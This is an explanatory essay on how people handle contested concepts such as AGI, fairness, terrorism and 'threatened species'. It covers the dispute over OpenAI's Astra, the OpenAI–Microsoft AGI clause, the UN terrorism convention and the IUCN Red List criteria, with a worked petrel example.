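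Astra's other scores were uneven. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Comparing Astra with people would require knowing how people would score on the same tests. The society relied on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Its list also includes Steve Wozniak's proposal that a machine should walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee, which a model can't attempt without a robot.

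The society also raised a difficulty about what the claim covers. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which was still under independent scrutiny when the society wrote. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Achievements spread over several systems don't necessarily belong to Astra. But OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", and on that definition it may not matter which of them did the work.

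Several of the most vocal participants in the dispute have changed their criteria for general intelligence. Marcus had helped develop the psychometric definition, but according to Forrester he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet, some of which look closer to tests of superintelligence. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Huang had also changed his criterion. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second declaration of the year, and that he had based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents.

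### Judging the definitions instead of the model

Aguilera Briones proposes a framework, DAF-AGI, for judging whether a definition of general intelligence is fit for public rulings, such as a decision on whether a law now applies. It scores each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria. A good definition can be turned into a test whose outcome competent people would agree on, and its results stay comparable over time. It also fixes a broad range of abilities in advance, makes clear whether the system must set its own goals, and specifies the person or standard for comparison. Aguilera Briones does not add up the scores, because a total would hide the disagreements.

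A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, who can check or appeal that decision, and who may revise the definition. A company's interest in the verdict gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to certify the system, though it doesn't make the company's definition wrong.

No family of definitions scored high on everything. The psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions did best, with three high scores each, and the task-performance definitions did worst. Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only a task-performance definition could support this claim. Mentioning a well-educated adult makes it more credible, but the psychometric definition requires a system to match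 that adult in every area, and the systems tested did not. A defender could reply that the stricter definitions set the bar too high. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument about which definition should govern and wants people to have it openly.

The framework has not been independently tested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and wrote the claim, and nobody has yet shown that other people would give the same scores. The scores also depend on what the definition is for. A rule meant to trigger precautions early may be able to tolerate false alarms, so a looser definition might serve it better. Astra has already made some of the evidence outdated, since the verdict on learning efficiency rested on a 2025 competition whose best entry solved 24 percent of the puzzles. This doesn't affect the definitions' scores, which don't depend on any model's results.

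### Gallie's conditions, tried on AGI

Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's conditions in AGI and leaves open whether it meets them all. AGI easily meets the early ones. Saying that a company has built AGI credits it with an achievement, one with many parts that people rank differently. The concept is also open to revision. Musser recalls that when programs beat people at chess and Go, researchers redrew the boundary between human and machine intelligence to keep the two apart. Gallie would roughly expect this change, which critics call moving the goalposts, because new cases show people what they did and didn't admire in the old ones.

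Gallie also required that each party use the word against rival uses and have some appreciation of its rivals' criteria. Marcus and Brockman clearly meet this condition. Huang offered no criteria and showed no sign of having considered anyone else's, so he may fail it, though van der Burg would drop the requirement.

The condition that general intelligence may not meet is a shared exemplar, an original achievement that every party claims to be carrying on. The best candidate is the human being. ARC Prize calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence", and nearly all the definitions refer to them. The families of definitions could then be like Gallie's fast and accurate bowlers, who value different qualities of the same original team. One family emphasizes the range of what people can do, another their usefulness at work, and another how quickly they learn.

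AGI doesn't fit Gallie's condition perfectly. Gallie had in mind a tradition that people consciously continue, and nobody builds AI to carry on the tradition of being human. The parties also use different humans as the standard. Chollet's puzzles use an ordinary person, and the psychometric definition uses a well-educated one. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and some researchers have designed tests meant for agents at any level of intelligence. They treat a person as one example among many possible ones. Even they presumably accept that people are intelligent across a wide range of tasks, which is all van der Burg's looser version of the condition requires. AGI therefore meets that version, but whether it meets Gallie's own is a close call.

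His last condition, that competition plausibly improves the achievement, seems to fit general intelligence better than it fit democracy. Chollet's group rebuilt its puzzles after developers beat the first version with sheer computing power, and it learned from Astra's performance on the third version that it had been wrong about the limits of machines. But companies also have an incentive to improve their scores without improving much else.

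AGI therefore resembles Gallie's own examples about as closely as they resemble one another. This resemblance is a reason to expect a stubborn dispute, but it doesn't show that the dispute will be permanent, just as it didn't for democracy.

### Why the dispute might end anyway

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to a destination with vague edges, which matter only as you get close. Someone driving from Paris to the Alps doesn't need to know which hill counts as the first Alp. The word works well for most of the journey, and later the driver is among peaks that everyone would call Alps. On this view, the September 2026 dispute was about borderline cases. Brockman made a similar point to Stratechery, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

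Recent progress gives this view some support. If machines keep closing the gaps that critics point to, they will eventually meet most of the rival definitions. People may still disagree about when AGI arrived, as they might about when a man went bald, without caring much. But the comparison assumes that progress toward one definition is progress toward the others. Bach wants systems that learn from less text and use less computing power, while OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. A company could satisfy every employer without getting any closer to what Bach wants. And if Irving is right that the exact boundaries of the concept matter as AGI gets closer, they matter now, while companies are deciding whether to slow down.

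Other people expect researchers to settle on one measure of general intelligence, and they can cite temperature as a precedent. Early alcohol and mercury thermometers gave different readings between the same fixed points, and for a long time nobody could show which was right. In the nineteenth century, physicists developed a theory of heat that gave them a scale independent of any particular liquid. AI researchers may still be at the earlier stage, with competing measures and no theory to show which is right.

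A single measure works fairly well for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This has not been true of machines. Aguilera Briones says three leading definitions are "not three estimates of one quantity" but three quantities, and Astra's uneven scores support this view. Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test, because the concept is "general" intelligence. If machines' abilities evened out, a single measure would become much more useful, and Walsh might be wrong.

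Scientists can also end an argument by accepting an authority's decision. Astronomers voted in 2006 on what counts as a planet, and most textbooks stopped listing Pluto as one. Nobody has that authority over what counts as AGI. The AGI Society compared Astra with the proposed tests but issued no ruling, and Huang and Marcus would probably not have changed their positions if it had.

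## Agreeing on a use without agreeing on the meaning

People who disagree about the meaning of fairness or terrorism still have to allocate donor kidneys and try hijackers. While the disagreement continues, they can settle for now how the disputed word will be used, replace it with a more exact one, decide cases without discussing their deeper reasons, or drop the word and list what it was supposed to cover.

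### Fixing a use for the time being

Far more patients need kidneys than there are donated kidneys, so every transplant service needs some view of how to share them fairly. Some people think whoever has waited longest should go first, while others think a kidney likely to last for decades shouldn't go to a man of eighty when a woman of thirty is on the list. In 2014 the United States transplant network adopted a formula that offers the longest-lasting kidneys first to the patients it expects to live longest after the operation. For other kidneys, years of waiting still count heavily. The argument about fairness was still unresolved, but a surgeon who thinks the formula unjust to older patients can follow it and still publish criticism of it.

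The philosopher Norman Care, writing in the debate that Gallie started, called this kind of settlement *practical closure*. People fix one use of a concept for a time and a purpose, while still disagreeing about whether it is the right one. Care thought that without such closure people couldn't answer basic questions about their own institutions.

Closure requires someone whose ruling the parties will accept even when they think it mistaken. It also helps if they expect the question to come up again. The surgeon can put up with losing because the network revises its rules from time to time, but a permanent formula would give the losers more reason to disobey.

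Closure can also work too well. After twenty years, doctors who never heard the original argument may assume that the formula defines fairness. The political theorist Michael Freeden, who studies ideologies, uses the term *decontestation* for the process by which a disputed concept acquires a settled meaning within some body of thought. Socialists and free-market liberals both praise freedom, but each movement ties the word to its other ideas, such as equality or private property, until members rarely need to ask what it means. Political decisions can have the same effect. A parliament that passes an equal pay law has picked one of several meanings of equality, at least for wages.

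People who agree to practical closure, in Care's sense, know what they have left open, while a loyal party member may not realise there was anything to argue about. Official categories can easily move from the first situation to the second, because most people who come across them never see the committee's minutes.

### Replacing the word with a more exact one

In ordinary English, "fish" once covered whales. Zoologists replaced that loose concept with a narrower one, roughly cold-blooded animals with backbones and gills that live in water. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this example in 1950 to illustrate *explication*, the replacement of a vague concept with a more precise one for a particular purpose. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false, and he gave four standards for judging it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one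 to replace it in most cases, though Carnap allowed large differences. It should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, which in science means useful for stating many general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three standards allow.

Explication works best when everyone uses the concept for the same purpose. Zoologists wanted to generalise about animals, and counting whales as fish made that harder. Catholics in colonial Quebec counted beaver as fish to decide what they could eat on days when the Church forbade meat but allowed fish. They weren't making a mistake in zoology, because the fasting rule didn't depend on whether beavers have gills.

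People who dispute a word often disagree about what a definition of it should be for. A political scientist might replace "democratic" with "having changed its government through an election at least twice". This definition is exact, and fruitful for comparing a hundred countries. Someone who thinks democracy is mainly about citizens taking part in politics will object that the new concept isn't similar enough to the old one, and the two will again be arguing about which parts of democracy matter most.

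Brun's *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* addresses debates over democracy, power and autonomy with an approach based on reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. This at least means that a proposed replacement for a concept has to be tested against examples. But two people who start with different judgements about those examples could each reach a good fit and still disagree.

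The computer scientist Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, proposes defining a concept by an "essence", the features that everyone accepts as necessary, together with a map of the options people disagree about. He takes the essence of intelligence to be adaptivity. He also finds that existing definitions of intelligence describe three different things: acting rationally in the moment, learning over a lifetime, and a much fuller set of abilities that includes language, feelings and cooperation.

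This could help researchers see where they disagree. It would help a rule-maker less, because the part everyone accepts is so thin. A law that took effect once machines became adaptive would have taken effect decades ago. Rosenbloom concedes that an essence loses much of a concept's richness. He also derived his essences from existing definitions and his own judgement, without formally consulting other researchers, so consensus on them has yet to be shown.

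### Settling cases and leaving the reasons alone

In the 1980s the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment offenders deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime for their cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime rates. The commission gave up on both theories, and Stephen Breyer, one of the members, later said they couldn't work out a rational scheme. They based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had been giving, and offered modest reasons for particular departures from those averages.

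The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such a settlement an *incompletely theorized agreement*. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994), he gives the protection of endangered species as another example. People who think human beings have obligations to other species can vote for the same law as people who want stable ecosystems or who hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine.

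People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Legislators who can't settle how safe a factory should be may tell a regulator to make it as safe as is "feasible", or they may protect "threatened" species without saying which ones they are. Sunstein counts such agreements as incompletely theorized too, but they leave officials who were not party to them to decide what the principle requires. He also describes an intermediate case, in which people accept a rule such as a ban on racial discrimination but disagree about both the theory behind it and its application to affirmative action.

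In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) focuses mainly on agreements about particular outcomes and the low-level rules that explain them. He advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular. Committees often do the opposite and look for a vaguer word that everyone can accept.

One advantage of such agreements is that judges with little time can decide cases without first settling what justice is. Another is that the losers, in Sunstein's phrase, "lose a decision, but not the world". A judge who rules against a protester on narrow grounds hasn't told him that his whole idea of liberty is wrong, and the protester may win next time. Sunstein doesn't think such agreements guarantee good results. A rule that barred people under twenty from working would be bad even if everyone agreed on its meaning. He points out that the Sentencing Commission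 may have built past judges' ignorance or prejudice into its averages.

Such an agreement also holds only while people's different reasons for it support the same decision. Suppose engineers want to build a badly needed road through the only home of a small snail. Biologists have studied the snail thoroughly and found no medicine in it, and no other species depends on it. People who supported the law for the sake of medicines or stable ecosystems now have little reason to stop the road, while those who believe in obligations to other species have as much reason as before.

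In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed applying Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They saw researchers dividing into one group worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and another worried about much more advanced systems. They thought the division was exaggerated, and feared that politicians would treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. They suggested that both groups back the same policies for their own reasons. For example, both could support restraint in publishing research that is easy to misuse, with one group thinking of criminals and their victims and the other of the eventual open development of very powerful AI. They saw similar opportunities for agreement on military AI, disinformation and protecting citizens from manipulation.

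As a precedent they cite the scientists whose campaign against missile defences helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But those scientists also shared a new theory of how nuclear deterrence works, which they were spreading. The example is therefore stronger evidence that a united front is valuable than that people with different theories can maintain one.

The main objection to the proposal is that such agreements hide conflicts that return later. Suppose both groups persuade developers not to publish their most capable models. Ten years on, three companies own every powerful system. The researchers who worried about surveillance and abuse of power now want the models published, and the others still want them withheld. Neither group's concerns have changed, but the companies have built their businesses around the rule.

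Stix and Maas concede much of this. They call such an agreement a stopgap, and warn that it may break down over some future question because nobody has worked out its limits. It might also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. They most criticize agreements that stop at a principle such as "responsible AI development", which they think would suppress the argument without producing any action. They propose tying every agreement to a concrete policy. This prevents empty agreements, but the imaginary rule about publishing models was concrete, and the agreement on it still broke down. Its supporters would have done better to write down their different reasons at the start, so that each group could see which later cases would divide them.

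### Dropping the word and listing the cases

Governments have dealt with terrorism largely by agreeing on particular acts they all want to stop. A 1970 treaty covers the seizure of aircraft, one from 1979 covers hostage-taking, and others cover attacks on diplomats, ships and offshore platforms. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2013) lists sixteen such treaties, protocols and amendments, dating from 1963 to 2005. A court trying a man under the 1970 treaty has to decide whether he took over the plane, but not whether he is a terrorist or a freedom fighter.

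Since 2000 diplomats have also been negotiating a comprehensive convention against terrorism. They have come fairly close to agreeing on the definition. The draft makes it an offence to cause death, serious injury or serious damage, unlawfully and intentionally, in order "to intimidate a population" or to force a government or international organisation to do something. The talks stalled over draft article 3, which determines whose violence the convention leaves to other laws.

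One version, which the coordinator of the talks circulated in 2002, excludes from the convention the activities of "armed forces during an armed conflict". A rival version from the Organization of the Islamic Conference replaces "armed forces" with "the parties" and adds "including in situations of foreign occupation", so a group fighting an occupying army could more easily argue that the convention didn't apply to it. The coordinator's text also exempts soldiers on official duty to the extent that other international law governs what they do. The rival text exempts them only to the extent that they comply with that law, so a soldier who acted illegally might be guilty of terrorism. Delegates could agree on every fact about a bombing and still want different versions.

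Much of the coordinator's wording came from the 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings, which states had already adopted. Presumably states found the same wording harder to accept in a convention that would set the limits of terrorism as a whole.

The deadlock continues. In autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, several delegations called for an agreed definition. Some speakers insisted on separating terrorism from legitimate struggles against foreign occupation, and others thought it might be premature to start formal treaty negotiations. The General Assembly's legal committee recommended another working group for 2026. On 1 July 2026 the Assembly again called on states to make every effort to conclude the convention, as part of a wider resolution on counter-terrorism. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global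 Counter-Terrorism Strategy* records a vote of 140 to 3 and a complaint from Mexico's delegate about "legal vagueness and fragmentation".

Saul (2026) points out in *A House Divided* that the Assembly had adopted every previous review of the strategy by consensus. The three opponents, Argentina, Israel and the United States, gave reasons that had little to do with the definition, so the vote is not evidence that talks on the definition have got worse. The United Nations' 2026 page of the same name shows that the legal committee returned to the subject in October and was still to set up a working group to finish the draft. IANS's *India calls for early adoption of international pact against terrorism* (2026) reports that India, which first proposed such a convention in 1996, was again pressing for it.

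Listing specific acts works only if people can recognise them without relying on the word "terrorism", as they can with hijacking. The list also leaves gaps when an attacker does something that isn't on it. A man who drives a lorry into a crowd has hijacked no plane, taken no hostages and set off no bomb. He is still guilty of murder under national law, so the gap matters mostly when countries need a treaty to cooperate.

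The other weakness is that other rules still use the dropped word. When states drew up a treaty against financing terrorism in 1999, they had to specify which acts nobody may finance. They attached a list of earlier treaties, then added a general clause covering other attacks meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. For that limited purpose they agreed on something very like a definition, which is practical closure in Care's sense.

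The Security Council has gone further by requiring every state to act against terrorism without giving a binding definition of the term. ACHRS's *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (2026) criticises states for filling the gap with vague and overly broad definitions, which then affect police powers, financial sanctions and immigration decisions. Listing specific crimes such as hijacking lets states prosecute them without agreeing on what "terrorism" means, but it doesn't protect protesters whose government defines the word to include them.

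### The contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived. OpenAI would decide when it had arrived, and its charter defined AGI by economically valuable work. Willison remarks that such an agreement needs something more concrete.

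In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. It would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This was a kind of explication, but it did badly on Carnap's standard of similarity. A company might earn that much from a machine that did one lucrative thing, while a system as versatile as any person might earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The test made more sense if its purpose was to ensure that investors got their money before their rights ended. It wasn't perfectly exact either, since someone would have had to judge whether a system could generate profits it hadn't yet made.

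In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI (2025) announced that "once AGI is declared by OpenAI", a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement named no panel members and gave no test. It also gave the panel no power to declare AGI itself, so the panel could act only if OpenAI made a declaration. The agreement also limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it tried to build AGI from OpenAI's technology before any declaration. This limit served as a measurable proxy until someone ruled on whether AGI had been reached.

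On 27 February 2026, a joint statement reproduced by Willison said that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that dropped both. The terms do not mention AGI, and they continue OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

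| What depended on the clause | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

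As the table shows, the move to dates had begun in October, when the licence to models and products stopped depending on AGI. The companies' motives for dropping the remaining links to AGI are not on record. The April announcement mentions simplifying the partnership and making it more predictable, but those aims could justify almost any fixed date. It doesn't say whether anyone had tried to assemble the panel or define its task.

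The change came early enough that the argument over GPT-6 Astra did not become a contract dispute. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusivity, so OpenAI would have had a financial reason to make one and Microsoft a reason to resist it. Lawyers might have had to consider whether Greg Brockman made such a declaration when he spoke of "the AGI era" in September 2026, but under the April terms no payment depended on the answer.

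The drawback of a fixed date is that it doesn't change with what the systems can do. If OpenAI builds something in 2028 that everyone calls AGI, Microsoft's licence will still run through 2032. Two companies can accept that, since each can estimate what a date is worth to it. A rule meant to protect people from dangerous models can't rely on a fixed date, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

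## How the Red List and the psychiatric manual write their criteria

IUCN and the American Psychiatric Association wrote detailed criteria for "threatened" and "mental disorder", since a fixed date can't replace either term the way one replaced AGI in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. A species counts as threatened on IUCN's Red List if it meets any one of the criteria, while the association's rules for diagnosing depression require at least five of nine symptoms. The designs differ largely because the two bodies faced different disputes.

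### How much danger, and what counts as a disorder

Hardly any biologist disputed what extinction is, and nearly everyone in conservation agreed that many species were heading for it. They disagreed mostly about how close a particular species was to extinction. A few hundred plants on one cliff may have lived there safely for ten thousand years, while a fish species with millions of adults may be collapsing. They also disagreed somewhat about values, since some people want strong evidence before raising an alarm and others don't.

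Psychiatrists had similar trouble judging individual patients, but they also disagreed about what a mental disorder is. From 1960 the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that mental illness was a myth, a medical name for problems in living. Most of his colleagues rejected this, but the 1973 dispute over homosexuality showed that they struggled to explain why some conditions belonged in the DSM and others didn't. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who brokered the settlement, proposed that a disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function. Homosexuality didn't meet this criterion, so it was removed from the manual.

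In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and philosophy, offered the best-known definition of a disorder, which he called a *harmful dysfunction*. Some internal mechanism must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of their culture. An adult who can't read because nobody taught him suffers harm but has no disorder. Nor does a woman whose heart formed on the right side of her chest, a fault in development, if it works normally.

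The two-part test explains why the American doctor Samuel Cartwright was wrong in 1851 when he claimed to have discovered a disease that made enslaved people run away. Slave owners thought running away was harmful, but on Wakefield's account it was not a disease, because no mental mechanism has failed in a person who wants to be free.

Wakefield wanted dysfunction to be a matter of fact, but few of the facts are known. Nobody knows for certain what natural selection shaped sadness to do, so nobody can say exactly when it has stopped doing it. The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino objected in 1995 that some abilities whose loss people count as a disorder are probably by-products of evolution with no function of their own. They thought "disorder" was a loose category with typical and borderline members, which no exact definition would fit. Wakefield's definition still helps people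 state a disagreement. The two psychiatrists who disagreed about the grieving widow could ask whether they differ over the harm she suffers or over whether she has a dysfunction.

The association's own definition is more cautious. In the current edition, a mental disorder is a syndrome, meaning a group of symptoms that tend to occur together, with a "clinically significant disturbance" in thinking, emotion or behaviour. The disturbance must reflect a dysfunction in the processes underlying mental functioning, but the manual doesn't explain how to recognise one. Disorders are "usually" associated with significant distress or disability. The definition excludes expectable responses to a loss, such as a death, and conflicts between a person and society unless a dysfunction causes them. The manual also notes that no definition can capture every aspect of every disorder it contains.

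A clinician diagnosing depression normally applies the manual's criteria for depression, not its general definition of mental disorder, and trusts that the committee made the criteria fit that definition.

### From "in danger" to numbers

IUCN also began with definitions in words. Animal Info's *Notes on the IUCN Red List Categories* reproduces those in use in the 1980s. An Endangered species was "in danger of extinction" and unlikely to survive if the causes continued. A Vulnerable species was one believed likely to become Endangered in the near future. Two botanists could agree on every fact about an orchid and still give it different labels, because the definitions didn't specify how unlikely survival had to be or how soon "the near future" was.

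In *Quantification of extinction risk*, Mace, Collar and colleagues trace the Red List's numerical criteria to the 1980s, when policymakers and planners increasingly relied on the list. Specialists discussed a revision at a symposium in 1984 without producing a single proposal. IUCN (1994) later published a new system whose first stated aim was that different people should be able to apply it consistently. The system was also meant to allow comparisons between very different kinds of species and to let readers see how each species got its label.

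Drafting the Red List criteria took more than five years. *Background to IUCN's system for classifying threatened species* (2000), a paper IUCN wrote for CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, describes how the biologists Georgina Mace and Russell Lande began in 1991 by defining each category as a probability of extinction within a certain time. Their proposal suited mainly vertebrates. At a workshop the next year, separate groups wrote criteria for higher vertebrates, lower vertebrates, invertebrates and plants. Eight people continued the work and found so much overlap between the four sets that they merged them into one. Specialists tried a draft on more than 500 species, including mosses, cacti, crocodiles and goats.

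The drafters stopped defining each category as a certain probability of extinction. They couldn't show that a given population size or rate of decline corresponded to the stated probability, and they knew that calculations of extinction risk could be too optimistic. They kept the probability as one of five criteria. The Red List is still meant to track extinction risk, but a species can be listed as Endangered without anyone having calculated its risk.

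### Criteria A to E

IUCN (2012) sets out the current rules in full. They have five criteria, and the table gives the main thresholds. "Mature individuals" are those able to reproduce.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fall in numbers over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 30% or more | 50% or more | 80% or more |
| B. Small range, by outer boundary | Under 20,000 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 100 km² |
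| B. Small range, by area occupied | Under 2,000 km² | Under 500 km² | Under 10 km² |
| C. Small and declining population | Under 10,000 mature individuals | Under 2,500 | Under 250 |
| D. Very small population | Under 1,000 mature individuals | Under 250 | Under 50 |
| E. Calculated chance of extinction | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 50% in 10 years or three generations |

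Criterion A has higher thresholds, of 50, 70 and 90 percent, for past declines whose causes are understood, reversible and no longer active. Criterion B requires two of three warning signs as well as a small range, because many species have lived in small areas for a very long time. The signs are a continuing decline, extreme fluctuations, and a population that is badly fragmented or confined to a few places. Criterion C also requires evidence of continuing decline. Under criterion D, a species with a larger population can still be Vulnerable if it lives in such a tiny area, typically under 20 km², that one event could quickly bring it close to extinction.

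The numerical thresholds have less scientific basis than they appear to, and IUCN has been open about this. In 1994 it described them as levels that people generally judged appropriate, "even if no formal justification for these values exists". Theory helped most in setting the thresholds for population size. Very small populations can die out through chance or inbreeding, and the CITES paper estimates that a species needs at least 250 to 500 individuals to avoid short-term genetic damage. No comparable theory links the size of a species' range to its risk of extinction, so specialists set the thresholds for criterion B by trial and error on real species.

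The thresholds for decline are practical too. In its guidelines for assessors, IUCN (2024) explains that a top threshold much closer to 100 percent might let a species die out before anyone could classify it as Critically Endangered, while a bottom threshold much below 30 percent would pick up too many ordinary fluctuations. IUCN accepts that the thresholds are subjective but denies that they are arbitrary. It defends them as useful because each category contains a reasonable share of species, rather than almost none or almost all. The residents of the block of flats had the same kind of reason for starting the night at ten o'clock. It is a good reason, although the list may be less useful to a fishing fleet than to conservationists.

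### Why a generation counts for more than a year

Criterion A measures a species' decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A generation is the average age of the parents of newborns. Suppose a vole and a seabird both lose 2 percent of their numbers every year. The vole breeds within its first year, so assessors look back ten years, find a fall of about 18 percent and don't list it under criterion A. The seabird's generation is twenty years, so they look back sixty years, find a fall of about 70 percent and list it as Endangered.

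Akçakaya and colleagues point out that a long-lived species can decline as quickly as a short-lived one but then recovers much more slowly. If the threat stops, the voles could recover in a few seasons, whereas the seabirds might need most of a century. A fixed period for every species would therefore understate the danger to long-lived ones.

Scaling the assessment period to generation length causes a problem with hunted animals. Hunters often kill the oldest and largest, which lowers the average age of parents and so shortens the generation. Assessors then look back over a shorter period, which can reduce the measured decline and lower the category, and that might encourage more hunting. IUCN therefore tells assessors to use the generation length from before the disturbance.

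Looking back only three generations also misses older declines. A species that people slaughtered two centuries ago, and that has been stable at a tenth of its former numbers ever since, can qualify as Least Concern, the lowest category. Akçakaya and colleagues reply that the Red List measures the current risk of extinction, and that IUCN has since developed a separate assessment of recovery.

### Classifying an invented petrel

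In an invented example, assessors examine a seabird, the grey-backed petrel, in 2026. Its generation length is fifteen years, so the three-generation period for criterion A goes back forty-five years, to 1981. Ornithologists counted 12,000 mature birds in 1981 and 5,400 in 2026. The birds nest on eight islands inside a boundary of 14,000 km², of which they occupy 600 km². Rats that arrive on ships kill the chicks, and each island could lose its colony separately.

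- Under criterion A, the population has fallen by 55 percent and the rats are still there. The petrel is Endangered.
- Under criterion B, both measures of its range are small enough for Vulnerable but not for Endangered. It also shows two of the warning signs, since it has no more than ten locations and is still declining. The petrel is Vulnerable.
- Under criterion C, it has fewer than 10,000 mature birds and has declined by more than the required 10 percent over three generations. The petrel is Vulnerable.
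- Under criterion D, it has far too many birds to qualify.
- Under criterion E, nobody has calculated a chance of extinction.

IUCN lists the petrel as Endangered because a species gets the most serious category it reaches under any of the five criteria. IUCN compares this to the way emergency doctors concentrate on a patient's worst symptom.

The rule has been hard to explain. According to the CITES paper, many users at first thought that one set of criteria couldn't suit all species. The drafters thought of the criteria as independent filters, so it doesn't matter if some are useless for a given species. Whales range so widely that they would never meet criterion B, however close to extinction they came, but they can still meet A, C or D. Assessors also don't need to know why a species is in trouble, so the petrel would still be Endangered if its numbers had halved for no known reason.

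### When the evidence is missing

Biologists know very little about most species, and much of the Red List system therefore deals with missing evidence. Akçakaya and colleagues describe three ways of handling it. Assessors can use whichever criteria the data allow, work with a range of plausible values, or declare the species Data Deficient.

If nobody had counted the petrels in 1981 or 2026, assessors could still map the islands and use criterion B, which requires no count of birds, and the petrel would be Vulnerable. Criterion B is the most widely used of the five. Akçakaya and colleagues present the variety of criteria as a strength, and it clearly is one for a poorly known beetle that nobody could otherwise classify. But the petrel would drop a category because of a gap in the records. Under a rule that takes the worst result, applying fewer criteria can only leave a species in the same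 category or move it to a lower threat category. IUCN acknowledges that scarce data make it easy to miss species, and suggests this as a reason for cautious thresholds in criteria A to D.

Assessors can partly fill such gaps with weaker evidence. IUCN grades evidence, from strongest to weakest, as observed (such as a complete count), estimated, inferred or suspected. Under criterion A, assessors may use a suspected fall in numbers, based for instance on the spread of a disease or the loss of habitat. Criteria C and D require at least an estimate of the population. So reports of rats on six more islands might support listing the petrel under A, if assessors could explain how many birds the rats were likely to have killed, but not under C.

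Data often exist but are uncertain. Suppose the ornithologists of 1981 counted from a boat in fog, and the true number could have been anywhere from 9,000 to 30,000. This year's number could be anywhere from 4,800 to 6,000. The petrel is Vulnerable if its population fell from 9,000 to 6,000, a loss of a third, but Critically Endangered if it fell from 30,000 to 4,800, a loss of 84 percent. Assessors still have to choose one category to publish.

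IUCN wants assessors to be "precautionary but realistic" when they choose a category. Under its guidelines, they should first exclude extreme or unlikely values. If the remaining plausible values lead to several threatened categories, they should normally choose the most serious one. IUCN also discourages worst-case reasoning. An assessor who thinks it far-fetched to combine the highest old count with the lowest new one would probably settle on Endangered, while a more anxious colleague might choose Critically Endangered.

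IUCN tries to limit this freedom by asking assessors to take the same attitude to risk for every species on the global list, whether beetle or tiger. Some assessors use software that lets them set how much risk they will tolerate, and IUCN suggests a value slightly more cautious than the midpoint. The setting must not depend on a species' economic importance or the cost of saving it, but according to the guidelines it does reflect values.

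Assessors need judgement even when they have good counts. In one worked example in the guidelines, a species with a generation of twenty years had 20,000 mature individuals in 1961 and 14,000 in 1981. Assessors in 2001 must estimate the decline since 1941 from these two counts. If the species declined only between the counts, it lost 30 percent, just enough for Vulnerable. If it lost a constant share of its numbers every year from 1941 to 2001, the decline is about 66 percent. If it lost a constant number of individuals every year, the decline is about 69 percent, and if the rate of decline doubled each generation, it is about 76 percent. Any of these last three patterns makes the species Endangered. Assessors must therefore explain the pattern they assume, for example by showing that loggers cleared about the same area of forest each year.

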